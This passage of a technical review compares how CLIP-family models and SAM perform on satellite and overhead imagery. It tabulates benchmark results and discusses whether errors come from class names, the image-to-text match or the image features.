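| Food101 | dishes | 92.9 | 72.7 | +20.2 |
| ImageNet | everyday objects | 75.3 | 75.8 | −0.5 |
| Flowers102 | flower species | 78.7 | 90.4 | −11.7 |
| RESISC45 | overhead scenes | 71.6 | 83.4 | −11.8 |
| EuroSAT | satellite land cover | 59.9 | 97.1 | −37.2 |
| KITTI | distance to the nearest car | 23.1 | 63.6 | −40.5 |

On the satellite dataset RESISC45, CLIP falls short of a supervised classifier by about as much as it does on photographs of flowers. Its shortfall is much larger on EuroSAT, the other satellite dataset, and larger still only on KITTI, which consists of ordinary street photographs. The RESISC45 shortfall may be understated, because the supervised classifier had only 70 training images per class, compared with 1,000 for EuroSAT, and more labelled images would probably have raised its score.

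### Newer models and more datasets

*SATIN* (2023) combined 27 satellite datasets into one benchmark, on which the best vision-language model tested reached 52.0%. In June 2026, Baltzi and colleagues tested 17 model variants on 12 datasets. The table shows three of the ten generic variants. MetaCLIP-2.5B is Meta's reconstruction of CLIP, trained on 2.5 billion image–text pairs. SigLIP2 is a 2025 Google model trained by scoring each image–text pairing separately. CLIP and MetaCLIP use the ViT-L/14 encoder, and SigLIP2 uses ViT-L/16. All scores are zero-shot accuracies in per cent, obtained with several text templates written for overhead images.

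| Dataset | Classes | Metres per pixel | CLIP | MetaCLIP-2.5B | SigLIP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHU-RS19 | 19 | up to 0.5 | 85.5 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| Optimal-31 | 31 | not given | 80.7 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| PatternNet | 38 | 0.06–4.7 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 78.9 |
| RESISC45 | 45 | 0.2–30 | 71.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| AID | 30 | 0.5–8 | 69.4 | 78.9 | 74.7 |
| RSC11 | 11 | 0.2 | 66.2 | 63.1 | 70.5 |
| MLRSNet | 46 | 0.1–10 | 65.6 | 70.7 | 70.2 |
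| SIRI-WHU | 12 | 2 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 62.9 |
| RSSCN7 | 7 | not given | 64.2 | 68.9 | 70.3 |
| EuroSAT | 10 | 10 | 63.3 | 60.8 | 54.5 |
| RSICB256 | 35 | 0.3–3 | 48.9 | 44.0 | 44.4 |
| RSICB128 | 45 | 0.3–3 | 40.2 | 39.5 | 39.8 |
| **Average** | | | **66.4** | **68.6** | **68.3** |

The average counts every dataset equally, although WHU-RS19 has about 1,000 images and MLRSNet has 109,000. If every image counted equally instead, CLIP's average would be 62.6%.

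The newer models average only about 2 points higher than the original CLIP, and both are worse on EuroSAT. MetaCLIP averaged 65.3% when trained on 400 million pairs, the same number as CLIP, and training on six times as much web data added 3.3 points. A larger encoder helped CLIP more, with the move from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 raising its average from 59.9% to 66.4%.

### What makes a dataset hard?

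The number of classes explains little of the variation in CLIP's accuracy across datasets. CLIP averages 64.7% on the four datasets with 12 classes or fewer and 67.2% on the other eight. RESISC45 and RSICB128 both have 45 classes, but CLIP's scores on them differ by 31 percentage points.

Resolution seems to matter for some models. RSC11, SIRI-WHU and EuroSAT have similar numbers of classes, but their pixels cover 0.2, 2 and 10 m respectively. CLIP's accuracy is nearly the same on all three (66%, 65% and 63%), while SigLIP2's drops from 71% to 63% to 55%. The datasets also have different class lists, so this comparison is only suggestive.

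The labels probably matter more. PatternNet and RSICB256 both have images 256 pixels wide, with similar resolutions and numbers of classes (38 and 35), but CLIP scores 27 points higher on PatternNet. *Meta-Prompting with Open-Source Language Models* (Promponas, Baltzi and colleagues, 2026) describes PatternNet as designed to reduce ambiguity between classes. All ten generic models scored lowest on RSICB128 and second-lowest on RSICB256, so the cause probably lies in those two datasets rather than in a quirk of one model.

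CLIP scored 55.1% on Wang and colleagues' test set, which has 70 classes. Some class names overlap, making errors almost unavoidable. The classes include "apartment", "detached house" and "residential land", so a picture of detached houses fits two of them, but only one answer counts as correct.

CLIP is even less accurate when class names describe what a place is used for. The roof of an office block can look much like the roof of a hospital. On fMoW, where many labels state a building's purpose, Wang and colleagues measured 26.2% accuracy over 62 classes. Fine distinctions are also difficult, even with few options. When they used CLIP to grade road smoothness on a five-step scale, it was right 25.4% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing.

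CLIP does very well on classes with a distinctive shape. Wang and colleagues separately measured ten classes, including tennis courts, wind turbines, cemeteries and airports. CLIP averaged 93.6% on those in Million-AID, compared with 57.9% over all 51 classes in that dataset, and 86.5% on those in PatternNet. They don't state whether CLIP chose from only these ten names or from the full list. A shorter list would account for part of the improvement. Even so, CLIP can clearly recognise such things from overhead.

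### Why do papers disagree about EuroSAT?

Lösche, Büyüktaş and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Adaptation Strategies for VLM-Based Federated Learning*, also tested the original ViT-L/14 before training it further. The model scored 44.8% zero-shot on EuroSAT, close to the 41.9% that Wang and colleagues reported but far below the 63.3% that Baltzi and colleagues reported. The table also includes the 2021 result and each team's score on RESISC45.

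| Study | Class names | Templates | EuroSAT test images | EuroSAT | RESISC45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radford and colleagues | own published list | variants of "a satellite photo of a {label}" | 5,000 | 59.9 | 71.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | not stated | not stated | 2,700 | 41.9 | 66.7 |
| Lösche and colleagues | copied from the dataset, underscores replaced | six for satellite images, averaged | official test split | 44.8 | 69.2 |
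| Baltzi and colleagues | not listed in full | ten for overhead images, averaged | all 27,000 | 63.3 | 71.6 |

The choice of test images can't explain a difference of 21 points. If the 2,700 images that Wang and colleagues used are a random sample, the 95% margin of error is about 2 points.

Templates can't explain it either. Baltzi and colleagues still got 63.0% on EuroSAT using ViT-L/14 with just one template. Across seven ways of describing the classes, five of them written by language models, accuracy stayed between 59.2% and 66.7%.

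A general difference in software is also unlikely. Wang and colleagues scored 66.7% on RESISC45 and 71.4% on PatternNet, close to the 67.0% and 71.8% that Baltzi and colleagues got with a single template on the same complete sets of images. On ImageNet, Lösche and colleagues got 75.6%, and the original paper reported 75.3%.

That leaves the class names as the most likely cause. EuroSAT's labels are short and run together, as in "PermanentCrop", and Lösche and colleagues changed only underscores. Baltzi and colleagues show example images under the names "Permanent Crop Land" and "Pasture Land", which are closer to ordinary English. OpenAI wrote both class names and templates for its tests and published them in *Prompts for Image Classification*. Many RESISC45 labels are already everyday words, such as "airport", which would explain why the four teams differ by only 5 points there. This is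 an inference by elimination, and a direct test would run both sets of names on the same images with the same template.

The choice of class names therefore changes the apparent size of the gap. The highest of CLIP's four EuroSAT scores is 34 points below the supervised score of 97.1%, and the lowest is 55 points below. An adapted model's EuroSAT score should be compared only with a generic model's score from the same paper, because different class names alone could produce an apparent gain of 20 points.

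### Do better templates or longer descriptions help?

Promponas and colleagues list ten templates, including "an aerial photo of a {}", "a top-down image showing a {}" and "an orthophoto depicting a {}". Averaging their text embeddings, instead of using a single satellite template, raised CLIP ViT-L/14's accuracy over the 12 datasets from 64.1% to 66.4%. Accuracy rose by 6.4 points on SIRI-WHU but fell by 0.9 points on RSC11.

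The set of templates helped seven of the ten generic models, but three of the four SigLIP and SigLIP2 variants did slightly worse with it than with the single template. Baltzi and colleagues nevertheless write that the set consistently beats the single template. The best generic result without any correction to the embeddings was 69.8%, which SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 averaged with the simpler single template. It averaged 68.3% with the set.

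The two studies also tested descriptions written by large language models (LLMs). The idea is that a class name leaves out what a place looks like from above, and an LLM can supply it. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-5 receives a description of the dataset and writes about 30 to 36 questions suited to it.
2. A smaller open model, such as LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, answers each question four times for every class. This gives at least 120 short descriptions per class.
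3. The average of the descriptions' text embeddings represents the class, as with templates.

The descriptions made little difference on average. LLaMA's were better than the set of templates for five of the ten generic models and worse for the other five. CLIP ViT-L/14's accuracy fell from 66.4% with the templates to 63.7% with LLaMA's descriptions, and it was also lower with descriptions from the other four LLMs than with the templates. Accuracy changed much more on individual datasets. With LLaMA's descriptions, CLIP gained 3.6 points on RSSCN7 but lost about 7 on each of SIRI-WHU, RSICB128 and RSICB256.

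Smaller encoders benefited more from extra templates and descriptions. Promponas and colleagues tested CLIP ViT-B/32 on five datasets, where it averaged 53.1% with one template, 59.5% with ten and 63.4% with LLaMA's descriptions. On the same datasets, ViT-L/14 averaged 67.9%, 71.2% and 70.5% respectively. This may be why their paper presents the method more favourably than the larger study by much the same team.

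Baltzi and colleagues attribute the disappointing results to noise. A classifier needs text that separates one class from the others, and an accurate description may not do that. For example, a description of a residential area that mentions trees and roads also fits a park. Averaging many such descriptions can bring the embeddings of different classes closer together.

To support this explanation, they measured how typical each text is for CLIP's text encoder. They shifted and rescaled the text embeddings using reference statistics, a step called whitening, so that typical embeddings lie near the origin. If $\tilde{t}$ is a whitened embedding with $D$ dimensions, a standard Gaussian distribution gives it the log-likelihood

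$$\log p(t) = -\frac{1}{2}\left(D\log(2\pi) + \lVert \tilde{t} \rVert^2\right)$$

The further an embedding lies from the origin, the lower its likelihood. The templates had a substantially higher average likelihood than the descriptions from all five LLMs. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because an unusual sentence can still separate two classes well. The descriptions seem to contain useful information, since LLaMA's beat the set of templates for nine of the ten generic models when Baltzi and colleagues also centred the image embeddings.

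## Is the fault in CLIP's image features or in their match with text?

Most of CLIP's errors on satellite scenes come from matching images to text, since the image features usually contain enough information to identify the scene. Linear probes give the clearest evidence, because they learn from labelled image embeddings and use no text. *RemoteCLIP* cites OpenAI's results for the largest CLIP, a ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel input. The model scored 59.6% on EuroSAT and 71.7% on RESISC45 zero-shot. A linear probe on the same frozen image encoder scored 98.1% and 94.9%, more than any of the 11 other vision models in the comparison.

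The 23-point gap on RESISC45 is within CLIP's usual range of 10 to 25 points, but the 38.5-point gap on EuroSAT is far above it.

A high probe score doesn't prove that better sentences would close the gap. The probe learns from the labels how a dataset's makers separated, say, pasture from other low vegetation, which a sentence might not convey. With thousands of training images, it can also pick up differences that are faint in the embeddings. Tests with only a few labelled images per class better show how easy those differences are to find.

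### Learning from a few labelled images

Dimitrovski, Spasev and Kitanovski (2025), in *Few-Shot Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification with CLIP and Prompt Learning*, tested the original ViT-B/16 on nine overhead datasets with 1 to 16 labelled images per class. They compared zero-shot classification, a linear probe and four kinds of prompt learning. Prompt learning replaces the words of a template with vectors and adjusts these until CLIP classifies the labelled images correctly, while CLIP's weights stay frozen.

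- **CoOp** learns four vectors that precede the class name, so only the text embeddings change.
- **CoCoOp** adds a small network that adjusts the vectors to each image.
- **MaPLe** inserts learned vectors into nine layers of both encoders, so the image embeddings change too.
- **PromptSRC** also works on both encoders, and penalises outputs that drift away from those of the original CLIP.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three random draws of the labelled images. The numbers in the headings are labelled images per class.

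| Dataset | Zero-shot | Probe, 1 | Probe, 16 | CoOp, 16 | MaPLe, 16 | PromptSRC, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 49.6 | 49.2 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 92.8 | 92.7 |
| UC Merced | 67.1 | 54.5 | 91.9 | 93.3 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| RESISC45 | 60.7 | 41.5 | 77.8 | 84.0 | 86.5 | 87.7 |
| AID | 64.2 | 53.5 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 91.2 | 93.3 |
| RSSCN7 | 72.9 | 57.6 | 85.5 | 88.2 | 89.3 | 88.3 |
| Optimal-31 | 72.8 | 50.5 | 86.1 | 90.9 | 91.9 | 93.4 |
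| SIRI-WHU | 48.5 | 46.5 | 83.7 | 84.7 | 88.7 | 89.0 |
| CLRS | 59.0 | 33.1 | 70.1 | 77.0 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| MLRSNet | 55.3 | 38.0 | 78.0 | 78.1 | 82.9 | 85.0 |
| **Average** | **61.1** | **47.1** | **82.7** | **85.5** | **88.7** | **89.7** |

The probe averaged 14 points below zero-shot CLIP with one image per class and nearly matched it with two (60.6%). On individual datasets, it needed between two and eight images per class to outperform zero-shot CLIP. The class names therefore help, but only about as much as a few labelled images per class, whereas on ImageNet they help about as much as 16. The comparison with ImageNet is rough, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and a probe may need more examples to separate them.

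CoOp is the most useful method for locating the fault because it changes only the text side and leaves the image embeddings as they were. It raised average accuracy by 24 points. PromptSRC, which changes both sides, scored another 4 points higher. Changing both sides helped more on EuroSAT, where MaPLe beat CoOp by 10 points with 16 images per class and by 18 points with four.

With the best prompts, most of the remaining errors were between similar classes, such as dense and medium residential areas, railways and railway stations, or crops and pasture. The image features could have caused these errors, but so could the labels, since there is no natural boundary between dense and medium housing.

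Dimitrovski and colleagues also tested each dataset's learned prompts on the other eight datasets without further training, and accuracy generally dropped. PromptSRC did best on most pairs of datasets, while CoOp and CoCoOp did best only in isolated cases, such as going from RESISC45 to AID. If CoOp had learned a general way of describing overhead views, its prompts should have transferred well, so part of its 24-point gain probably comes from fitting one dataset's images and labelling conventions.

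In *Few-Shot Adaptation Benchmark for Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models* (2025), El Khoury, Zanella and colleagues ran a similar comparison on ten datasets. Their most detailed results are for the ViT-B/32 version of GeoRSCLIP, the CLIP model trained further on satellite images. Its zero-shot accuracy averaged 64.1%, and the table shows its average accuracy after learning from labelled images.

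| Method | What it changes | 1 per class | 4 per class | 16 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaskRes | adds a learned correction to each class's text embedding | 79.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| CoOp | learns vectors for the text prompt | 77.1 | 87.1 | 92.6 |
| Tip-Adapter | adds a comparison with stored embeddings of the labelled images | 71.3 | 86.4 | 94.0 |
| MaPLe | learns vectors inside both encoders | 75.6 | 84.7 | 90.4 |
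| CLIP-LoRA | trains small matrices added to the frozen weights of both encoders | 79.4 | 87.8 | 93.4 |

Shifting only the text embeddings, using one labelled image per class, raised the average by nearly 16 points. The gains were largest on RSICB128 (28.8% to 64.9%) and RSICB256 (45.1% to 70.5%), the two datasets where every generic model had its lowest zero-shot scores. This suggests that their class names are a large part of the difficulty. With 16 images per class, the best method was Tip-Adapter, which leaves both encoders unchanged. However, GeoRSCLIP's image encoder had already been trained on satellite images, so these results are weaker evidence about the original CLIP.

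### Centring the embeddings

The match with text can also be improved without labelled images. Baltzi and colleagues did this by centring, which means subtracting a dataset's mean image embedding from each of its image embeddings. This lowers each class's scores by that class's average over all the images, so an image gets the label whose original score was furthest above its class's average.

Suppose an image scores 0.26 for class A and 0.25 for class B, so CLIP chooses A. If the average scores are 0.25 for A and 0.22 for B, the image is above average by 0.01 for A and 0.03 for B, so CLIP chooses B after centring. Scaling the centred embedding back to length 1 doesn't affect this choice, because it multiplies all the image's scores by the same number.

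Centring subtracts the same vector from every image's features, which leaves the differences between images unchanged. It therefore adds no information to the image features, and any gain must come from a better match with the text.

The gains from centring depend heavily on the text. For the ten generic models, centring added an average of 1.6 points with the set of overhead templates and 3.1 with LLaMA's descriptions. CLIP ViT-L/14 gained only 0.3 points with the templates but 4.8 with the descriptions. Its best centred score was 69.1%, with descriptions from another language model, Qwen-2.5, which is 2.7 points above its best score without centring. Baltzi and colleagues give 4.8 points as the largest gain for any model, although their table includes a gain of 5.0 for MetaCLIP. A few combinations got worse, including the templates with SkyCLIP, a CLIP model that Wang and colleagues trained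 further on satellite images, which lost 1.2 points.

Centring helped much more with retrieval, where the user enters a class description and the model ranks all the images by how well they fit. Here the team centred the text embeddings instead. With $t_c$ for the text embedding of class $c$, $\bar t$ for the mean over all classes and $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$, the score becomes

$$(t_c - \bar t)\cdot u_i = t_c\cdot u_i - \bar t\cdot u_i$$

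The last term differs between images, so subtracting it keeps an image that scores highly for every description from appearing near the top of every ranking. In classification, the same subtraction would lower all of an image's class scores equally, so it couldn't change the label except through rescaling. The choice of side therefore depends on the task. Retrieval mAP rose for every model and every kind of text, by 9 to 17 points for CLIP ViT-L/14 and by more than 19 points in several tests of RemoteCLIP.

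CLIP's image and text embeddings can also match poorly on general images. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) traces the bag-of-words behavior to the comparison between image and text embeddings, not to either kind of embedding on its own. Applying a learned linear map to the text embeddings narrowed the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding on three of four datasets.

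Centring needs a batch of target images, so it can't help with a single picture. It can also cause errors when the classes are unbalanced. Suppose a batch contains only two images, both of forests. One scores 0.28 for forest and 0.22 for river, and the other scores 0.26 and 0.22, so CLIP labels both correctly. Centring subtracts the average scores, 0.27 and 0.22, which leaves the second image with −0.01 for forest and 0 for river, so its label becomes "river". Baltzi and colleagues computed each mean over a whole dataset and didn't test batches like this one.

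### Classifying a whole batch together

Centring uses only the average of the test images. Transductive inference goes further by classifying all the test images together, so that similar images tend to get the same label. El Khoury, Zanella and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Scene Classification*, developed such a method, RS-TransCLIP, which uses no labels and doesn't change CLIP's weights. It works as follows:

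1. CLIP compares each image with the class sentences as usual, which gives a first set of class probabilities $\hat y_{ik}$ for image $i$ and class $k$.
2. The software computes the similarity $w_{ij}$ between every two images from their embeddings.
3. It models each class as a Gaussian cloud of image embeddings. The centre of each cloud starts as the average of the eight images that CLIP most confidently assigned to that class.
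4. It updates the class probabilities $z_{ik}$ of each image, using the text, the clouds and the similar images together.
5. It recomputes the clouds from the new probabilities and repeats steps 4 and 5 until the results settle.

The update in step 4 is

$$z_{ik} \propto \hat y_{ik}\; p_{ik}\; \exp\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\, z_{jk}\Big)$$

where $p_{ik}$ measures how well image $i$ fits the cloud of class $k$. An image that CLIP first labelled "highway" can become "river" if it lies in the river cloud and most of the images like it are rivers. The factor $\hat y_{ik}$ keeps the result from straying too far from the original text-based prediction.

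RS-TransCLIP raised the average accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 over ten datasets from 65.8% to 77.1%, which removed a third of its errors. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 71.9% on EuroSAT and from 74.7% to 91.8% on PatternNet. Across all the models in the study, including satellite-adapted ones, the average gains ranged from 9.9 to 17.1 points. Encoding the roughly 10,000 images in AID took about 40 seconds, and RS-TransCLIP added about 2 seconds.

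These gains are further evidence that the image features are good, because grouping images by similarity can only help if images of the same class already lie close together. But grouping can't fix a group that starts with the wrong name. On RSICB128, RS-TransCLIP raised the accuracy of GeoRSCLIP ViT-B/32 from 29.0% to 42.8%, while TaskRes brought the same model to 64.9% with one labelled image per class.

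### When a batch contains only a few classes

These RS-TransCLIP results come from whole datasets, in which every class is present. A user who cuts one satellite image into tiles may have tiles of only forest and farmland, but still give CLIP ten class names. Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, tested this situation with CLIP ViT-B/16 and TransCLIP, the general method behind RS-TransCLIP. With all of EuroSAT in one batch, TransCLIP raised accuracy from 48.3% to 66.1%. In batches of 64 images with one to four classes, it lowered accuracy to 45.1%. Across 11 datasets, most of them ordinary photographs, TransCLIP averaged 26 points below zero-shot CLIP on such batches.

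This happens because this kind of clustering favours classes of equal size, so it tends to spread images over classes that aren't there. *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction* (2026) describes a related problem in unbalanced batches, where the common classes dominate the statistics and the estimates for rare classes get worse with each iteration.

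Zanella and colleagues proposed a correction called StatA, which ties the centre of each cloud to the class's text embedding. If $n_k$ images currently belong to class $k$ and $v_k$ is their average embedding, the centre is

$$\mu_k = \frac{n_k}{n_k+1}\,v_k + \frac{1}{n_k+1}\,t_k$$

StatA keeps a class with no images at its text embedding and takes 90% of the class centre from the images when there are nine. On EuroSAT, it beat zero-shot CLIP by 8.5 points in batches with one to four classes and by 19.0 points on the whole dataset, but fell 3.3 points below it in batches of 64 drawn from five or more classes.

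StatA keeps the text embeddings fixed even when they appear misplaced relative to the images. *Batch-Conditioned Semantic Anchors for Robust Transductive Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Mohammad, Behera and colleagues, 2026) introduces JPTA, a method that moves them. JPTA finds the single rotation that best aligns all the text embeddings with the image clusters, then moves each embedding part of the way there, by an amount that depends on how reliable the batch seems. On EuroSAT, it reached 70.6% accuracy both on the whole dataset and in batches with one to four classes. When the team kept the text embeddings fixed instead, average accuracy on three datasets fell by 10.7 points. Only one of the three, EuroSAT, consists of satellite images, but the result fits the diagnosis that the text embeddings are badly placed relative to the images.

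### How far is the image encoder at fault?

Two experiments suggest that the fault is in the image features instead. When Wang and colleagues trained CLIP further on satellite images, freezing the image encoder hurt accuracy more than freezing the text encoder. *RemoteCLIP* found that starting with a pretrained image encoder mattered more than starting with a pretrained text encoder.

Neither result establishes where the fault lies. Training can fix a mismatch by changing either encoder, and the image encoder may be better able to adapt. In ViT-L/14, it has 304 million parameters, compared with 124 million for the text encoder. The RemoteCLIP experiment compared pretrained encoders with untrained ones, so it mainly measured which encoder is harder to train from scratch on about 166,000 image–text pairs.

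The few-shot results are better evidence that the image features also need improvement. El Khoury and colleagues found that GeoRSCLIP beat the original CLIP with all five few-shot methods, although both used a ViT-B/32. Labelled images make the model less dependent on class names, so a lead that persists in few-shot tests suggests better image features. GeoRSCLIP also outperformed SkyCLIP with labelled images, even though their zero-shot averages were similar. A zero-shot score therefore doesn't reliably indicate how good a model's image features are.

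EuroSAT again stands out. With four labelled images per class, CoOp reached 68.7% with the original CLIP and 85.7% with GeoRSCLIP. MaPLe, which can also adjust the image side, reached 87.0% with the original CLIP and 84.7% with GeoRSCLIP. The two studies used different patch sizes and test images, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, the original image features seem to make EuroSAT's classes hard to learn from a few examples. Either further training or image-side prompts can apparently fix most of this problem.

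The share of zero-shot errors each method removes gives a rough estimate of how much each side is at fault. A linear probe trained on the full training sets removed 95% of the largest CLIP's errors on EuroSAT and 82% on RESISC45 without changing the image encoder. Those figures probably overstate the text's share, because the probe also learns each dataset's conventions from the labels. With 16 labelled images per class, CoOp removed 63% of ViT-B/16's errors across nine datasets by changing only the text side, and PromptSRC removed 74% by changing both. The match with text, including unclear class names, probably accounts for at least 60% of CLIP's errors on satellite scenes. The image features account for a smaller share, which seems to be largest on coarse images like EuroSAT's and when labelled examples are scarce.

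## How well does SAM outline objects from above when shown where they are?

When given a box around each object, SAM outlines solar panels and clouds in overhead imagery about as accurately as models trained for those tasks. It scores about 10 points of IoU lower than specialized models on buildings, and it fails on roads. SAM and SAM 2 take no text, so the poor match between images and words that causes most of CLIP's errors can't affect them. Any loss of accuracy must come from the image features, the prompt, or what SAM learned to treat as one object.

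### The 2023 test

*Segment anything, from space?* (Ren, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) reports the first broad test of SAM on overhead imagery. A draft circulated in April 2023, the month of SAM's release. The test used eight public datasets. Four show solar panels or buildings at about 0.3 m per pixel, and two show roads and land cover at 0.5 m. The other two show field boundaries at 10 m and clouds at 30 m.

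They tested two ways of using SAM. In the first, another model supplied the prompt. They trained a U-Net, a standard network that labels every pixel, on each dataset and drew the smallest box around each connected patch it found. SAM then outlined whatever was in the box. For point prompts, they instead took a point from each true mask, either at random or as far from the edge as possible, and kept the candidate mask that SAM ranked first.

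The second set-up simulates a person labelling images. It takes boxes from the true masks. After a click, a person would pick the best of SAM's three candidate masks, so the software picks the one with the highest IoU with the true mask. It places further clicks in the middle of the largest remaining error.

The table gives IoU in per cent, from Ren and colleagues. The published U-Nets are versions that other researchers had tuned for each dataset.

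| Method | Solar panels | Buildings | Roads | Clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published U-Net | 81.1 | 79.5 | 62.9 | 86.1 |
| The team's own U-Net | 78.4 | 72.5 | 58.4 | 72.9 |
| SAM, true box | 81.1 | 69.6 | 7.5 | 86.5 |
| SAM, box from the team's U-Net | 75.8 | 64.4 | 7.4 | 72.3 |
| SAM, centre point, best of three masks | 74.2 | 64.4 | 11.5 | 78.6 |
| SAM, centre point, top-ranked mask | 48.2 | 40.4 | 7.2 | 65.6 |
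| SAM, random point, best of three masks | 64.2 | 61.0 | 11.4 | 77.5 |
| SAM, random point, top-ranked mask | 40.0 | 36.8 | 7.2 | 64.7 |

These scores pool all the pixels of a dataset, so they aren't comparable with the scores in the SAM papers, which are averaged over objects. Pooling also hides some errors. If SAM merges two neighbouring houses into one mask, the score doesn't change, because every pixel in the mask still belongs to a building.

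Ground-truth boxes give SAM an advantage over a U-Net because they show where every object is, while the U-Net has to find the objects as well as outline them. When SAM was instead given boxes drawn around the masks from the team's own U-Net, its masks scored lower than the U-Net's on all four datasets.

SAM can improve another model's masks on images unlike that model's training data. *Zero-Shot Refinement of Buildings' Segmentation Models using SAM* (2023) reports a 5.47% increase in IoU on buildings from such a dataset. In *Assessing SAM for Tree Crown Instance Segmentation from Drone Imagery* (2025), SAM improved some of a trained detector's outlines and made others worse, notably where stitching the drone photographs together had left artefacts.

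Ren and colleagues found that SAM trailed trained models by a wider margin on most overhead datasets than it had on photographs. In their draft, they answered the question in the title with "no" for SAM as released, but in the final paper they say that SAM often generalises well. The table has the same scores in both versions, so only the emphasis changed.

Accuracy on buildings also varied a lot between cities. Given a centre point and scored on the best of its three masks, SAM reached 91.7 in Austin but 56.6 in Khartoum, while a published U-Net scored 81.9 and 73.6. The city figures may be unreliable, because SAM's top-ranked masks scored at least 46.5 in every city but only 40.4 overall, which is impossible if the city and overall scores pool the same pixels.

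### Why points do worse than boxes

Unlike a box, a point doesn't indicate how large the object is. A point on a roof could mean a solar panel, the whole roof or the whole block. SAM often produced a good mask but ranked it too low. On buildings, choosing the best of its three candidates instead of the top-ranked one raised IoU from 40.4 to 64.4. For both buildings and solar panels, this choice accounts for about four-fifths of the IoU difference between prompting with a centre point and prompting with a true box.

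Ambiguous points are a problem on ordinary photographs too, so this isn't purely a domain gap. The position of the point mattered less. Ren and colleagues write that it has little effect, which is about right for roads and clouds. On solar panels, though, a prompt at the center scored 8 to 10 points higher than one placed at random.

In *PointSAM*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test that included SAM 2. They gave each model one random point on the object and one outside it. The table shows the mean IoU over objects. The last two columns are for versions they trained further on each dataset's masks.

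| Dataset | SAM | SAM 2 | SAM, trained further | SAM 2, trained further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NWPU VHR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 58.1 | 58.3 | 78.7 | 81.8 |
| WHU (buildings) | 61.0 | 60.0 | 77.2 | 78.8 |
| HRSID (radar images of ships near shore) | 46.6 | 35.4 | 63.3 | 67.5 |

On the first two datasets, SAM with a single point scores 16 to 24 points below a trained model. But its scores there are close to the 58.5 it averaged after one click on Meta's 37 varied datasets, which suggests that overhead objects in visible light aren't unusually hard for SAM. The comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues used small versions of the models and added the outside point.

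SAM 2 scores within about a point of SAM on the two optical datasets and 11 points lower on radar ships, although it clearly outperformed SAM on Meta's datasets. For the models as released, Liu and colleagues' results with single-point prompts don't support their claim that SAM 2 generalises better.

More points can even reduce accuracy. With three random points on each ship and three outside, SAM's IoU on the radar images fell from 46.6 to 28.3. Ren and colleagues, however, found that accuracy rose steadily with the number of points. The results probably differ because Ren and colleagues placed each point in the middle of an error region, while a random point on a small ship can easily land on its edge.

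SAM can also merge objects that are crowded together. Liu and colleagues show that a single point can produce one mask over several neighbouring objects, and that adding points marked as background can remove the extra ones. Boxes don't always prevent merging. In *Prompting Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Ship Instance Segmentation in SAR Imagery* (2026), SAM 2 used boxes from a trained detector to outline ships in radar images. At sea it reached about 89% of the IoU of a model trained on ship outlines, but in port it sometimes merged ships that were close together. Some of the shortfall at sea may come from the labels, because SAM 2's outlines were tighter than the hand-drawn ones.

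### What counts as one road or one field?

SAM learned what an object is from masks on photographs, where most objects have visible ends, but a road in an overhead image can continue past every edge. Ren and colleagues treated each connected stretch of road in the labels as one object, and they reported that SAM often outlined only a piece with a uniform surface. It also stopped where trees, vehicles or buildings hid the road.

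A mask that perfectly covers a tenth of a road network has an IoU of 0.1, which is about what the team measured. SAM can therefore outline part of a network accurately and still receive a low score. Prompting with a box helps little, probably because a box around a connected network takes in most of the image.

Newer results support this explanation. *Remote SAMsing* (de Carvalho, de Carvalho Júnior and colleagues, 2026) used SAM 2.1 to divide whole scenes into segments and compared these with labelled objects. The table gives the percentage of objects matched with an IoU of at least 0.5, first by a single segment and then by the best combination of segments. The software chooses that combination using the true outline, so the last column is the upper limit on what joining segments could achieve.

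| Class | Metres per pixel | Single segment | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular irrigated fields | 4.78 | 100 | 100 |
| Crop fields | 4.78 | 94.8 | 95.2 |
| Cars | 0.05 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| Cars | 0.24 | 81.4 | 81.5 |
| Buildings | 0.24 | 81.2 | 95.1 |
| Buildings | 0.05 | 67.9 | 94.9 |
| Roads | 0.24 | 60.5 | 79.1 |
| Paved ground | 0.05 | 33.3 | 42.2 |
| Low vegetation | 0.05 | 32.3 | 36.6 |

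SAM 2 evidently places many road edges well enough, though the sample was only 43 roads, all from one scene in Brasília. Much of the remaining difficulty is deciding which pieces belong together. The 2023 failure holds for a single prompt on a whole road network, but it doesn't show that SAM can't detect roads from above. Paved ground and low vegetation, which like roads have no natural unit, did worst. Buildings do have one, but many still needed several segments, partly because SAM 2 separates sunlit roof from shadow and partly because the software had cut the scene into tiles.

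The results for fields changed more. In 2023, Ren and colleagues prompted SAM with a grid of points and extracted the edges between the resulting masks. SAM split the fields too finely, and its boundaries scored an IoU of 10.1, against 37.0 for a U-Net and 43.9 for a network that combined images from several dates. The measure was strict, because the true boundaries were lines 2 pixels wide, and shifting such a line sideways by one pixel cuts its IoU to a third. But the U-Net did far better on the same measure.

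SAM 2 matched 95% of the Brazilian crop fields with a single segment each, even though the image used false colours. Those fields are large, and their edges are sharper at 4.78 m per pixel than at 10 m. The earlier failure therefore doesn't extend to large fields with clear edges. When neighbouring fields grow the same crop and have no visible boundary between them, no model could draw that boundary from one picture.

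### Small objects and enlarged images

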